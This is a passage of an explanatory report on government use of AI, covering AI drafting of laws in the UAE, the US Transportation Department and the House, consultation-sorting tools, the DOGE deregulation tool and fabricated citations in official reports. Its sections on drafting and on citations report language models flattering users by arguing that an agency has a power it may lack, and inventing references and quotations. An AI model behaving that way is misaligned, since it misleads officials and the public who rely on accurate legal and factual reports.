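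Forethought warns that coordination tools could also help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. Tools that make promises believable also make threats believable, so groups might race to commit themselves to harming anyone who resists. Even a well-meant agreement could bind people to choices they later regret, so an institution that adopted such tools to decide faster would need some way to undo its decisions.

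### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues question an assumption behind much of the argument for adoption, that a more capable government is a good thing. They borrow Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A country can leave the corridor by becoming a "despotic Leviathan", which suppresses its citizens, or an "absent Leviathan", which cannot protect them. Their paper considers how artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks, could push a country towards either outcome.

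AI could make governments more despotic by making it easy to watch people and enforce every rule. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Police can use discretion with those drivers, but the regulator could enforce the law strictly on every car running the software. That may be good for road safety, but a state that enforced all its laws this way could not show mercy or overlook outdated laws. AI could also concentrate control, because a few leaders could direct work that once needed the cooperation of thousands of officials.

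Private groups might adopt AI faster than the state does. They could hide money in financial structures too intricate for officials to follow, or act through more AI agents than any regulator could track. A government that could no longer see what it was supposed to regulate would lose authority, and people might stop considering it legitimate. This is close to Vaintrob's fear and supports her conclusion that a government should not stay out of AI altogether.

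The corridor analysis is theoretical and gives no way to measure how close a country is to either edge. But it shows why the amount of AI in government is a poor target. Tools that let NIST test AI models and tools that let the police follow every citizen both raise the state's capacity and add to the count of federal AI uses, but they have very different effects on freedom.

Bullock and colleagues want governments to keep human judgement in automated agencies, hold AI systems accountable to elected officials and try new arrangements on a small scale first. They also recommend privacy technologies, which can let an agency check one fact about a person without seeing the rest of their record. Most of these measures need people, and an agency that uses AI to make up for lost staff has fewer officials left to check the system's decisions or refuse an improper order.

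## AI-assisted drafting of laws and rules

Drafting looks like the easiest government work to hand to a language model, because a model can write the text of a bill or rule in minutes. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has promised to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70% with AI. The US Department of Transportation wants to go from an idea to a complete draft rule in 30 days. Staff in the US House of Representatives have begun drafting bills with chatbots without any such plan. First drafts are faster in the American cases, and the Emirati system is still in development. There is no evidence in any of the three cases that a law or rule took effect sooner, and the new drafts in the House may be slowing down the lawyers who have to finish them.

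### What goes into a draft and what comes out

Suppose an official wants a rule that requires AI developers to report serious incidents within three days. She gives a model an instruction and, if she is careful, the statute that authorises the rule, the existing regulations and the evidence her agency has gathered. The model writes a preamble and the regulatory text. The preamble explains the problem, the evidence, the agency's legal authority and the alternatives the agency rejected, and judges rely on it when they decide whether the agency reasoned properly. The regulatory text, which is often much shorter, contains the binding words that go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agency rules.

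Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests that models can do some of a junior lawyer's work well: reviewing the literature, setting out competing views, looking for weaknesses in a proposal and improving its prose. They do worse on specific facts unless someone supplies the documents. They can also give different answers to the same question, so he advises officials to ask more than once and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning.

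Small mistakes matter more in legal text than in most prose, partly because a definition affects every sentence that uses the defined word. AI-written bills have sometimes defined "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from federal programmes, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. In the incident rule, companies would argue mostly about what counts as "serious", and a model can produce a dozen reasonable definitions without identifying the one the agency wants.

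Cross-references also break easily. If a rule binds "a developer described in section 4(b)" and a late edit turns 4(b) into 4(c), the rule may bind the wrong companies or nobody. One lawyer who has worked with the House's drafting office said AI drafts cited earlier statutes incorrectly. Models also invent references, which causes problems well beyond drafting.

Many bills amend existing law with instructions to, for example, strike one phrase from a particular paragraph and insert another. Such an instruction works only if that exact phrase is in the current law. A model that relies on its training data may reproduce wording that Congress has since changed, and the resulting instruction will look as convincing as a correct one.

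Statutory authority is probably the hardest part to check, and mistakes about it have become more dangerous. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Models tend to give users the answers they want, so asking one to show that the agency has a power will usually produce an argument that it does. Ascher recommends that officials ask for the strongest objections before any conclusion, and that the lawyers who review an answer also see the prompts that produced it. Even then, a lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would find it much harder to check a model's conclusion that the rule fits all of them.

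Ascher concludes that agencies should not use a model for a task when checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the task. Suppose a draft takes 100 hours to write by hand, and a model writes one in 20 minutes. If officials need 40 hours to check and repair it, they save about 60 hours. If they need 120, they lose about 20, even if the model writes the draft in 20 seconds. Ascher expects human review to be the limiting stage, so he wants agencies to generate no more text than their staff can properly review.

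### The Emirati promise of laws in weeks

On 14 April 2025, the UAE Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office within its General Secretariat. The office will lead work on a system to speed up the legislative process by up to 70% by saving time on research, drafting, evaluation and enactment (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). A month later, officials told people from federal and local government that they expected the legislative cycle to shrink from months to weeks (UAE Legislation, *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem*, 2025).

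The plan begins with a database that links federal and local laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI will compare these with one another and with legal developments abroad, looking for gaps and contradictions. It will then propose drafts for specialists to review. Once a law is in force, the system will track its effects and suggest changes. Human legislators will still approve and issue every law.

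The government set this out in more detail in a January 2026 white paper, written with the consultancy PwC and Presight, an AI company that belongs to the Emirati group G42 (UAE Legislation, *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper*, 2026). The paper calls the database a "unified regulatory digital twin", a live copy of the country's rules and how they operate. An official planning a licence for delivery drones could ask which existing laws applied to drones and how the new licence would interact with them.

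The 70% figure is ambiguous. A law that now takes ten months would take three if the figure means 70% less time, but almost six if it means that the process runs at 1.7 times its present speed. The official talk of going from months to weeks fits the first reading better. Because the promise is "up to" 70%, one unusually quick law would satisfy it.

On the first reading, AI would have to shorten stages that take up at least 70% of the total time. Under the white paper's proposal, however, humans would make the decision at every critical point, which takes time. Either those decisions cause little of the present delay, or officials will have to make them much faster, perhaps by looking less closely.

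Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* reports that one of the white paper's principles puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law". This priority is sensible, since the country's officials complain of redundant and overlapping regulations. A tool that finds two contradictory licensing rules could save businesses years of confusion, even if it drafted no laws. But the government has announced a numerical target for speed and none for coherence, which fits awkwardly with the principle.

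Faster rulemaking also burdens the people who have to follow the law. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects businesses to face more frequent rule changes and closer real-time supervision. Companies that need four months to change their systems will never fully comply with a rule that a ministry revises every three months. The officials' 2025 presentation included connecting the system directly to government databases so that it could monitor and enforce rules immediately. That would shorten the last stage of adaptation, but it would also bring the kind of strict automatic enforcement that worries Bullock and colleagues.

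The system has no track record yet. On 20 November 2026, Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said the government was still developing it and hoped to offer it to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). Nineteen months after the announcement, the 70% figure was still a target. Using the example of an AI agent that issues trade licences, she also said applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and challenge a wrong or biased decision.

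The UAE was already changing its laws quickly. In January 2026 Al Hammadi said that a reform programme had updated 90% of federal legislation, and she described this as the groundwork for the AI system, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026) adds that the work took four years, so the government doesn't seem short of drafting capacity. Its bills also face less organised opposition than those in most legislatures. The Federal National Council, half of whose 40 members are elected, debates bills, but the rulers can issue a law over its objections. If Emirati lawmaking does become 70% faster, a country whose institutions have more power to block laws should not expect the same gain from the same software.

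*AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, a post on Schneier on Security, describes the UAE's plan to use AI to help draft laws as more systematic than earlier experiments, such as a Brazilian politician's AI-written bill, but leaves open whether the plan is mostly hype. It says the UAE has promised to spend more than $3 billion to become an "AI-native" government by 2027.

### A transport rule in twenty minutes

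The US Department of Transportation writes safety rules, including those for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. In December 2025, it showed more than 100 employees how they might write such rules with its version of Gemini, Google's language model. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported on the plan in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six staff members.

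Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. He wanted the department to go from an idea for a rule to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. One attendee recalled the presenter at the demonstration saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing and staff could do the rest.

The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini, which produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens a rule to public comment. But one staff member said the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. If so, Gemini had written only the preamble, the part that explains the rule. The presenter reportedly also dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". A court could send a rule back if its preamble did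 not give a meaningful explanation.

The demonstration used only a few keywords, so it was a weak test of what Gemini could do with the statute, the existing regulations and crash data. Models have also improved since. The claim about Gemini's share of the work is a more lasting problem. Eighty per cent of the words in a rule need not take 80% of the time, because a page of standard background may take an hour and one sentence about braking distance may take a month of engineering. Staff also have to check the text Gemini drafts as well as write their own. Three attendees said the presenter showed little concern about errors, since staff would catch them. One employee took this to mean that rule writers would become proofreaders.

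Zerzan seemed unconcerned about quality. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he said, according to notes of the meeting. "We want good enough." He added that the department was "flooding the zone". There is a case for this, because an adequate rule this year may save more lives than an excellent one in five years, and an agency can improve it later. The case is strongest for rules that are easy to reverse and whose failures are mild. It is weak for pipeline rules, where the first sign of a bad rule could be an explosion.

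The department also has fewer people to decide what is good enough, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought agencies should try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

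If the department met its target, it would shorten only the beginning of the process. The hypothetical 48-month rule from earlier would still take 31 months. Saving 17 months matters when the technology being regulated changes every few months. But the White House reviewers, the public and the courts would have as much work as before on each rule, and many more rules to deal with if the department greatly increased its output.

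By January 2026 the Transportation Department had used AI to draft at least one rule, for the Federal Aviation Administration, according to a staff member briefed on it. The rule was still unpublished, so outsiders could not compare it with rules written by people or see how long its later stages took. Other departments may be trying something similar. Ascher notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents. Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no wider plan to write rules with AI, and one dismissed the Transportation Department's claim to be leading the way as marketing.

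Tools like the Treasury's that speed up rulemaking also speed up repeal, since an agency normally has to go through notice and comment to remove a rule as well as to make one. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. A government that used AI this way could draft much faster and end up with less oversight of AI than it started with.

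### The House lawyers who finish the drafts

The non-partisan lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into statutory language. In August 2026, Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and that the office was struggling to keep up. He interviewed eight current and former officials who work or have worked with the office. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, quotes one person who had advised the office on the technology as saying that its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write the same bill from scratch.

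This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it comes without timings. Lawyers are also likely to remember the terrible drafts and may not notice when a clean one came from a chatbot. Still, given the errors that officials described, fixing a chatbot's draft could plausibly take longer than writing a new one.

Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said, for example, that AI can't determine whether a benefit should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 credit cuts a person's tax bill by up to $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction saves $220 for someone who pays tax at 22% and nothing for someone who owes no tax. A grant can reach people who owe no tax, but Congress has to fund it. A chatbot can write any of these fluently, but the right one depends on whom the bill's sponsor wants to help.

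When a staffer sends a short memo saying that a member wants to help families pay for childcare, the lawyer knows what to ask. If the memo is replaced by twelve finished-looking pages containing a tax credit, the lawyer first has to find out whether the member or the chatbot chose the credit, and the staffer may not know. Engadget reports that officials told Politico that staff who use AI to draft proposals no longer have to learn the subject as deeply. "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," says Dooling, whom Ascher quotes making the same point about agencies.

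A staffer or lobbyist can use a chatbot to produce a bill in an afternoon, but the extra work falls on the drafting office. If AI drafts led to 50% more requests and each request took 20% longer to finish, the office would have 80% more work. Each staffer can therefore have a good reason to use AI even if the House as a whole gets slower.

The office was already busy. In the Congress of 2023–24 it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for every one that members introduced, and 21,484 amendments, according to March 2026 testimony by its head, Warren Burke, which Stan cites. In 2025 it had 78 attorneys, 59% more than in the 2019–20 Congress, but their average experience had fallen by 22%, and 58% of them had served for less than ten years.

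Hiring more lawyers does not help immediately, because the experts who draft bills in an area of law also have to train the newcomers. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, calls this a "training bottleneck". To get around it, he included four people who had worked in the office before and needed no training among the 11 attorneys he was adding that year. He also hoped to set up a small "floater team" that could move each week to whichever group of drafters had the worst backlog.

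It is unclear how much of the pressure comes from AI, which may be adding to an overload that would exist anyway. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* connects the flood of AI text with a 72% rise in requests to the office. But that figure, which comes from Burke, compares only the first 60 days of 2025 (5,623 requests) with the same days of 2023 (3,271), and he did not attribute the rise to AI. Members had also been introducing more bills for years, from 6,536 in the Congress of 2015–16 to 9,709 in 2021–22 and 10,564 in 2023–24. Almost four-fifths of that growth came before the 2023–24 Congress, the first to begin after ChatGPT's release. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) also presents the AI drafts as part of a decades-long decline in Congress's abilities.

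Large numbers of amendments are hard to manage. When the House considered the annual defence bill for 2025, members filed more than 1,387 amendments to a text of 1,008 pages. The House agreed to 338 of them, and the bill grew to 1,484 pages. One Republican aide now writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If many aides did the same, members could file far more amendments, but nobody would have more time to work out how they fit together.

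In 2025 Burke also described a new "formatting only" service at his office, which puts a client's own text into the proper form without any legal review. He presented it as a way to save the lawyers' attention for clients who want their advice. That may well be a good use of their time, since many bills are gestures that will never become law. But the service also lets an AI-written bill be introduced without any of the office's lawyers checking its substance. A committee might still catch the mistakes later, when more people have a stake in the text.

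The office itself is exploring AI. Engadget describes a tool, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a proposal would change current law. When the software can't work out where a change belongs, it returns an error, whereas a general chatbot is likely to make a plausible guess. The error is more useful to a drafter because it can be noticed in seconds, while a wrong guess might go unnoticed until a court reads the statute.

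### How to test a drafting tool

Almost everyone agrees that models help people start drafting. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that they could help people get from a blank page to some words faster. This is an informed opinion about the first draft, but the Emirati and American plans depend on how long it takes to produce a text that is fit to enact.

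The Congressional Research Service has tested language models on a related task, writing summaries of bills. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that the summaries met the agency's accuracy standards only about 3% of the time (Govly, 2026). The result is discouraging for drafting, since a summary at least starts from a finished text. But the figure doesn't show how bad the other 97% were. The models would still save a lot of time if most of those summaries contained one wrong date that an analyst could fix in a minute, but very little if the analyst had to reread the whole bill to find the error.

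A good test of AI-assisted drafting would measure the time spent repairing drafts. A drafting office could randomly assign 200 requests, half to lawyers working with AI and half to lawyers working without it. It would record every hour from the request to a text ready for introduction, including the hours staff spent answering questions. Other lawyers would then check the drafts for errors without knowing which had involved AI. The test should include amendments to long, old statutes as well as short new bills, because a model might do well on one and badly on the other. The office could also ask the sponsors' staff to explain their own bills.

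Such a test would go out of date quickly because the models keep improving. Some of the faults that House officials described look fixable. An AI agent can open the current law, confirm that it contains every phrase the draft would strike, and follow each cross-reference to its target. Conventional software can already do part of this. If better tools cut the time for checking a draft from 40 hours to five, agencies and legislatures would get much more from AI drafting than they do now.

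A bill's sponsor has to choose between a tax credit and a grant, because the answer isn't in any document. A well-designed drafting tool might prompt a staffer to specify whom the bill should help and what it should cost before drafting anything. The first draft would take longer, but the House's lawyers could save much of the time they now spend guessing what the sponsor wants.

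## Automated policy analysis

Rulemaking requires a lot of reading, including existing statutes and public comments, and language models can do much of it. They have made sorting comments and searching old law much faster, and in published tests they sort comments about as well as people do. There is much less evidence that they can estimate a policy's effects.

### Sorting responses to a consultation

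The UK government runs 500 to 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Analysing a consultation can take months and cost up to £100,000, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The incubator, a team of government engineers, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses.

Consult first searches all the answers to a question for recurring ideas and proposes a list of themes. Policy staff merge, split, reword and add themes until they are satisfied. A language model then reads each answer and assigns it one or more of the approved themes. In a consultation on cosmetic procedures, it might assign both "safety" and "compensation" to an answer about a clinic that injured a customer and then closed. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets officials open the original answers.

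The incubator tests Consult by having officials correct its work. It measures agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when Consult misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If Consult chooses themes A and B and the official chooses A, B and C, the score is 0.8.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test on a live consultation, which was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures in Scotland. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the results of the second, which used responses to a review of the water industry. The largest test, described in Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covered a consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers.

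| Consultation | F1, Consult against reviewers | F1, reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier consultation) |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

In the water review, Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The experts can't have read every response, because 22 hours allows only about 1.6 seconds for each. In the Scottish test, reviewers typically took 23 seconds to check one response. At that pace, checking 50,000 would take about 320 hours. Most of the saving therefore depends on accepting the tool's results for responses that nobody checks.

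Sorting is also only part of a consultation. People still design the survey, review the themes and write the report. The Department for Transport's own tool, CAT, had analysed 200,000 responses by the time the department published its evaluation. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the total cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. A saving of that size would make the process two to three times as fast, but none of these evaluations measured whether a policy took effect sooner. Consult itself is not yet in general use. In September 2026 the incubator was taking no new consultations and planned a wider rollout in 2027.

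### How much the agreement scores prove

In two of the three tests, Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other. In the benefits test, this may not mean that Consult outperformed them, because reviewers saw its answer before giving their own. People tend to accept an answer they have already been shown. Even if these reviewers didn't, the comparison would favour Consult because they all started from its answers. If two reviewers each keep 73% of Consult's answers and change the rest independently, Consult agrees with each of them 73% of the time. But both reviewers keep Consult's answer only about 53% of the time, and they may disagree about many of the others.

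In the Department for Transport's tests, CAT's F1 score for assigning themes was 0.93 when people corrected its work and 0.75 when they had sorted the answers without seeing it. CAT also found 90% of the final themes in the first kind of test and 75% in the second. The tests used different consultations, and the department improved the tool along the way, so anchoring may explain only part of the gap. Where the department could compare, CAT generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. This is good evidence that such a tool can replace a second human coder, though human coders disagree a lot.

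Scores also vary with the material. The benefits consultation included answers collected by a campaign website. In a first round of checking, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In a second round with one reviewer, it scored about 0.86. The incubator found this encouraging, but a score that nearly doubles between rounds is an unreliable basis for deciding how much checking to skip.

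### Views that go missing

Consult usually errs by leaving something out. In the benefits test, reviewers added 19,047 themes to answers and removed 6,498. In Scotland, they could label an answer "Other" if it gave a reason that was not on the list, and they did so 793 times, while Consult used the label 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", which means the tool had missed a reason that the person gave.

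People were partly responsible for the missing themes. The reviewers later said that most of these had been on Consult's original long list before it was condensed. They had also found approving the themes slow and mentally demanding. In the later benefits test, only 4.5% of answers fitted none of the approved themes.

The incubator argues that small errors rarely matter because officials care most about which themes are most common. The rankings mostly held up, although Consult and the reviewers put different themes first on one Scottish question. The argument works less well for rare views. If a tool misses a tenth of 3,000 complaints about cost, ministers still hear that people are worried about cost, but if it misses the one engineer who has noticed that a safety test cannot work, they may never find out. Consultations aren't decided by counting responses, and counts mean even less if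 campaigners can generate comments with AI. CAT deals with rare views by listing the important ones separately, as "golden insights".

### A search through San Francisco's laws

San Francisco's municipal code and its supervisors' resolutions contain nearly 16 million words. Over the decades, the city had required its departments to write hundreds of regular reports, many of which served little purpose. According to Apolitical's *STARA*, one department asked the City Attorney's Office which of the department's reporting rules were outdated or duplicated, and the office extended the question to the whole city.

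The office worked with RegLab, a Stanford University research group that had built a legal search tool called STARA. The tool uses language models to search a body of law for every provision of a given kind, in this case those that require a report. City staff then asked departments which reports were still useful. David Chiu, the City Attorney, turned the results into a 351-page ordinance to abolish or merge more than a third of the 528 reports, according to BABL AI's *Stanford AI Tool Targets Government “Policy Sludge” in Reform Push*. He said the city would probably never have attempted the project without STARA.

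In one comparison, STARA took 20 minutes and cost about 86 cents to do research that took two people 8 to 13.5 hours and cost $3,000, according to the chip company NVIDIA. STARA also found provisions missing from each of the existing human-made lists it was compared with, which covered federal crimes, reports required by Congress and San Francisco's commissions, according to *What Is the Law?*, RegLab's paper on the system.

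The city used STARA to answer a factual question, whether a provision requires a report, and asked people whether anyone needed that report. Mistakes were also fairly harmless. If the tool missed a useless report, a department would keep writing it. If the tool flagged a useful one, the department that used the report could object.

### The DOGE deregulation tool

DOGE planned to use AI much more broadly, to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. The plan, which became public in July 2025, was to run about 200,000 regulations through an AI tool and finish the cuts by the first anniversary of the president's inauguration, according to Thubron in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. DOGE's slides claimed that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used the tool to write "100% of deregulations". According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, the Department of Housing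 and Urban Development (HUD) had used it on 1,083 sections of its rules, and three HUD employees confirmed its recent use there.

*SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of records that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained, includes HUD's instructions to staff for using the tool. The model compared each section of a regulation with the statute behind it and marked whether the statute required that section. Staff could agree or disagree in a spreadsheet, and the software then drafted the documents needed to repeal the rule. Elimination was "the default case". Staff who wanted to keep a provision marked for deletion had to write three or four sentences explaining why it was essential, while those who wanted to delete one marked for keeping had to write only about one.

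According to Thubron's headline, the tool misread the law. With this design, a single such error can put a valid rule on the deletion list. A person must then notice the error and argue against it.

DOGE claimed that the tool would cut rulemaking time by more than 90%. In its presentation, DOGE assumed that people needed about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 comments, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. That is little more than a second per comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the assumption was "wildly incorrect" because even hurried reviews often took weeks.

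DOGE has since closed as a separate office. FedScoop could not establish whether HUD had repealed any rule on the tool's advice, and HUD's public list of AI uses does not mention the tool. HUD has withheld over 100 documents about how DOGE's team used AI to choose regulations, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Without those records, outsiders can't count the tool's mistakes or check how many the staff caught.

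### Five hundred errors in ten thousand provisions

If a tool checks whether 10,000 provisions are obsolete and is right 95% of the time, it makes 500 errors, and its output doesn't show which they are.

Now suppose that 1,000 of the provisions really are obsolete, and the tool is equally accurate on both kinds. It correctly flags 950 of them and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 provisions that are still needed. Its list has 1,400 entries, and almost a third are wrong. Reviewers who check only the list read only 14% of the provisions, but they won't find the 50 that the tool missed. If they catch nine in ten of the wrong flags, 45 needed provisions will still be removed.

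A missed provision leaves unnecessary text in the law, while a wrong flag can remove a protection, such as the ban on sex discrimination in mortgage assistance in HUD's regulations. When reviewers run out of time, the damage also depends on the default. An unchecked flag has no effect if the default is to keep the rule, but if the default is to delete it, the rule disappears unless the people it protects object later. They can object during the comment period on a repeal, but HUD's instructions also offered a faster procedure for repeals that staff expected to be uncontroversial.

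A 95% accurate tool could still be better than relying on people, who also make mistakes and often never do the search. An agency would need to know how often the tool flags provisions wrongly and how often it misses ones it should flag. It could estimate both rates by having lawyers check random samples of flagged and unflagged provisions.

### Estimating what a policy would do

An official who wants to know what a policy would achieve needs evidence about similar policies and predictions of what will happen if the government adopts this one and if it doesn't. The estimated effect is the difference between the two predictions.

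Policy Atlas, an AI tool built by the British innovation charity Nesta, finds and summarises research on policies from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots with 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care, among others. The pilots relied mainly on interviews and usage data to learn what officials found useful. Those methods can't show whether the officials' estimates became more accurate.

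Researchers can test predictions of events more directly by asking a model for a probability, waiting for the outcome and scoring the answer. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. On ForecastBench, a public test of this kind, the best human forecasters still beat the best language models in October 2025, but the gap was narrowing, and newer models may have closed it.

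Accurate forecasts of events would not prove that a model can estimate a policy's effects. Suppose a model predicts 100 serious AI incidents next year with a new reporting rule and 150 without it. If the government adopts the rule and 105 incidents occur, the first prediction was good. But nobody can observe the same year without the rule, so the claim that it prevented about 50 incidents remains untested. Governments can test a policy's effects by introducing it in randomly chosen places and comparing them with the rest, but this is hard to do with a rule that binds every frontier AI company at once.

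Old policies are an imperfect test of a model's predictions because the model may have read about the results during training. If a new policy needs five years to work, researchers must wait five years to score the prediction, and by then the model that made it will probably no longer be in use. Some researchers try to avoid the wait by asking models to answer as members of the public would.

DOGE used its tool to judge the effects of regulations without any such test. Three of the tool's nine criteria concerned economic harm, including whether a regulation's costs to private parties appeared to outweigh its public benefits. Yet according to the presentation, the tool would cover only "basic economic impact" at first, with a more complex analysis to follow in a month or so.

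### Where sorting becomes deciding

Counting how many people mentioned cost is a sorting task, but someone has to decide whether "too expensive" and "unfair to small firms" are one theme or two. That decision can determine which concern ranks first.

In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) analysed 63 United Nations documents about AI in four ways. In the most automated version that used a language model, a script sent the model each document separately, and the model returned 57 overlapping themes. The researchers merged these into nine using their own rules, and concluded that whoever writes such rules "decides which themes exist". Automation had moved human judgement to the beginning and end of the process, where it is easier to overlook. Five experts who read the documents themselves also noticed unstated assumptions that the models missed.

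Policy staff choose the themes in both Consult and CAT, and CAT's reviewers may remove any theme they consider unimportant for policy. This keeps people in charge, but those people work for the department that proposed the policy and could drop an awkward theme without realising they were being unfair. Publishing the long list of themes alongside the final one would let outsiders see which had been removed.

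DOGE's tool went beyond the legal question of whether a statute requires a rule, which is often hard to answer. It recommended an answer to the political question of whether the rule hurts innovation more than it helps the public. It also grouped public comments into arguments, with instructions for staff to choose the ones they believed belonged in the final rule. But an agency has to answer every significant comment, including those it would rather ignore.

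Turobov and Coyle recommend that analysts write down their method in advance, attach a quotation to every finding and leave interpretation to people. They also want a senior official in each department to approve the method, because even with a better model it would still be unclear who is accountable for the themes that reach a minister.

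## Fabricated citations and other errors in official reports

In April 2026 South Africa published a draft national AI policy and withdrew it the same month. At least six of its 67 academic sources did not exist, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. They appear to have been fabricated citations, which occur when a language model produces a reference to a source that does not exist or a quotation that its source does not contain. Careless use of AI delayed a policy that was supposed to help South Africa govern AI.

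### Why models invent references

Because language models work by predicting the next word, they cite famous papers more reliably than obscure ones. A famous paper appears in the training data many times with the same authors, title and year, so the most likely continuation is usually correct. An obscure paper may appear once or never, and the model then tends to combine pieces of similar references. *GhostCite* (2026), which tested 13 models, attributes the errors to models' limited knowledge of the literature. An earlier study, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), found that 90% of the real papers that models cited were among the most-cited tenth.

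The fabricated citations are convincing because most of their parts are real. A report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government cited a nonexistent book, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, with a publisher and page numbers. It named the author as Lisa Burton Crawford, a real law professor who wrote *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*.

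A search tool helps because the model can copy a reference from a page it has just opened. But the model may still produce one from memory or get a web address wrong. It may also cite a real page for a claim that isn't on it, which is harder to spot because the link works.

### How often models get references wrong

Two of the 2026 studies, *GhostCite* and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, looked mainly at academic references. The latter tested ten models. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* counted invented web addresses from models that could search. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that research a question online and write a report with links.

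| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Fabricated references | 11–57%, depending on the model |
| *GhostCite* | Invalid references | 14–95%, depending on the model |
| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* | Fabricated web addresses, with search | 3–13% |
| *Cited but Not Verified* | Working links, with search (strongest models) | Over 94% |
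| *Cited but Not Verified* | Factual accuracy, with search (strongest models) | 39–77% |

The studies used different models and counted different things, so the lower rates with search don't show exactly how much search helps. *GhostCite* found that search had no consistent effect. Later results show that search doesn't always stop models from inventing web addresses, although a 2025 study of medical links had concluded that it did.

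The low factual accuracy in the last row is more worrying than the broken links. An official who clicked on every link in such a report would find that nearly all worked and more than 80% led to relevant content, and might wrongly conclude that the claims were accurate. When the models searched more, their factual accuracy fell while their links stayed just as good.

Newer models probably do better than these, but their error rate would have to be very low to keep false references out of long reports. If 3% of references are false and the errors are independent, a report with 200 references will contain about six false ones, and nearly every such report will contain at least one. Even at a rate of one in a thousand, 18% of these reports would contain at least one.

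### Reports that governments had to correct

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind its rules for welfare recipients. After DEWR published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed errors in it and alerted the media, Fortune (2025) reported. The errors included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

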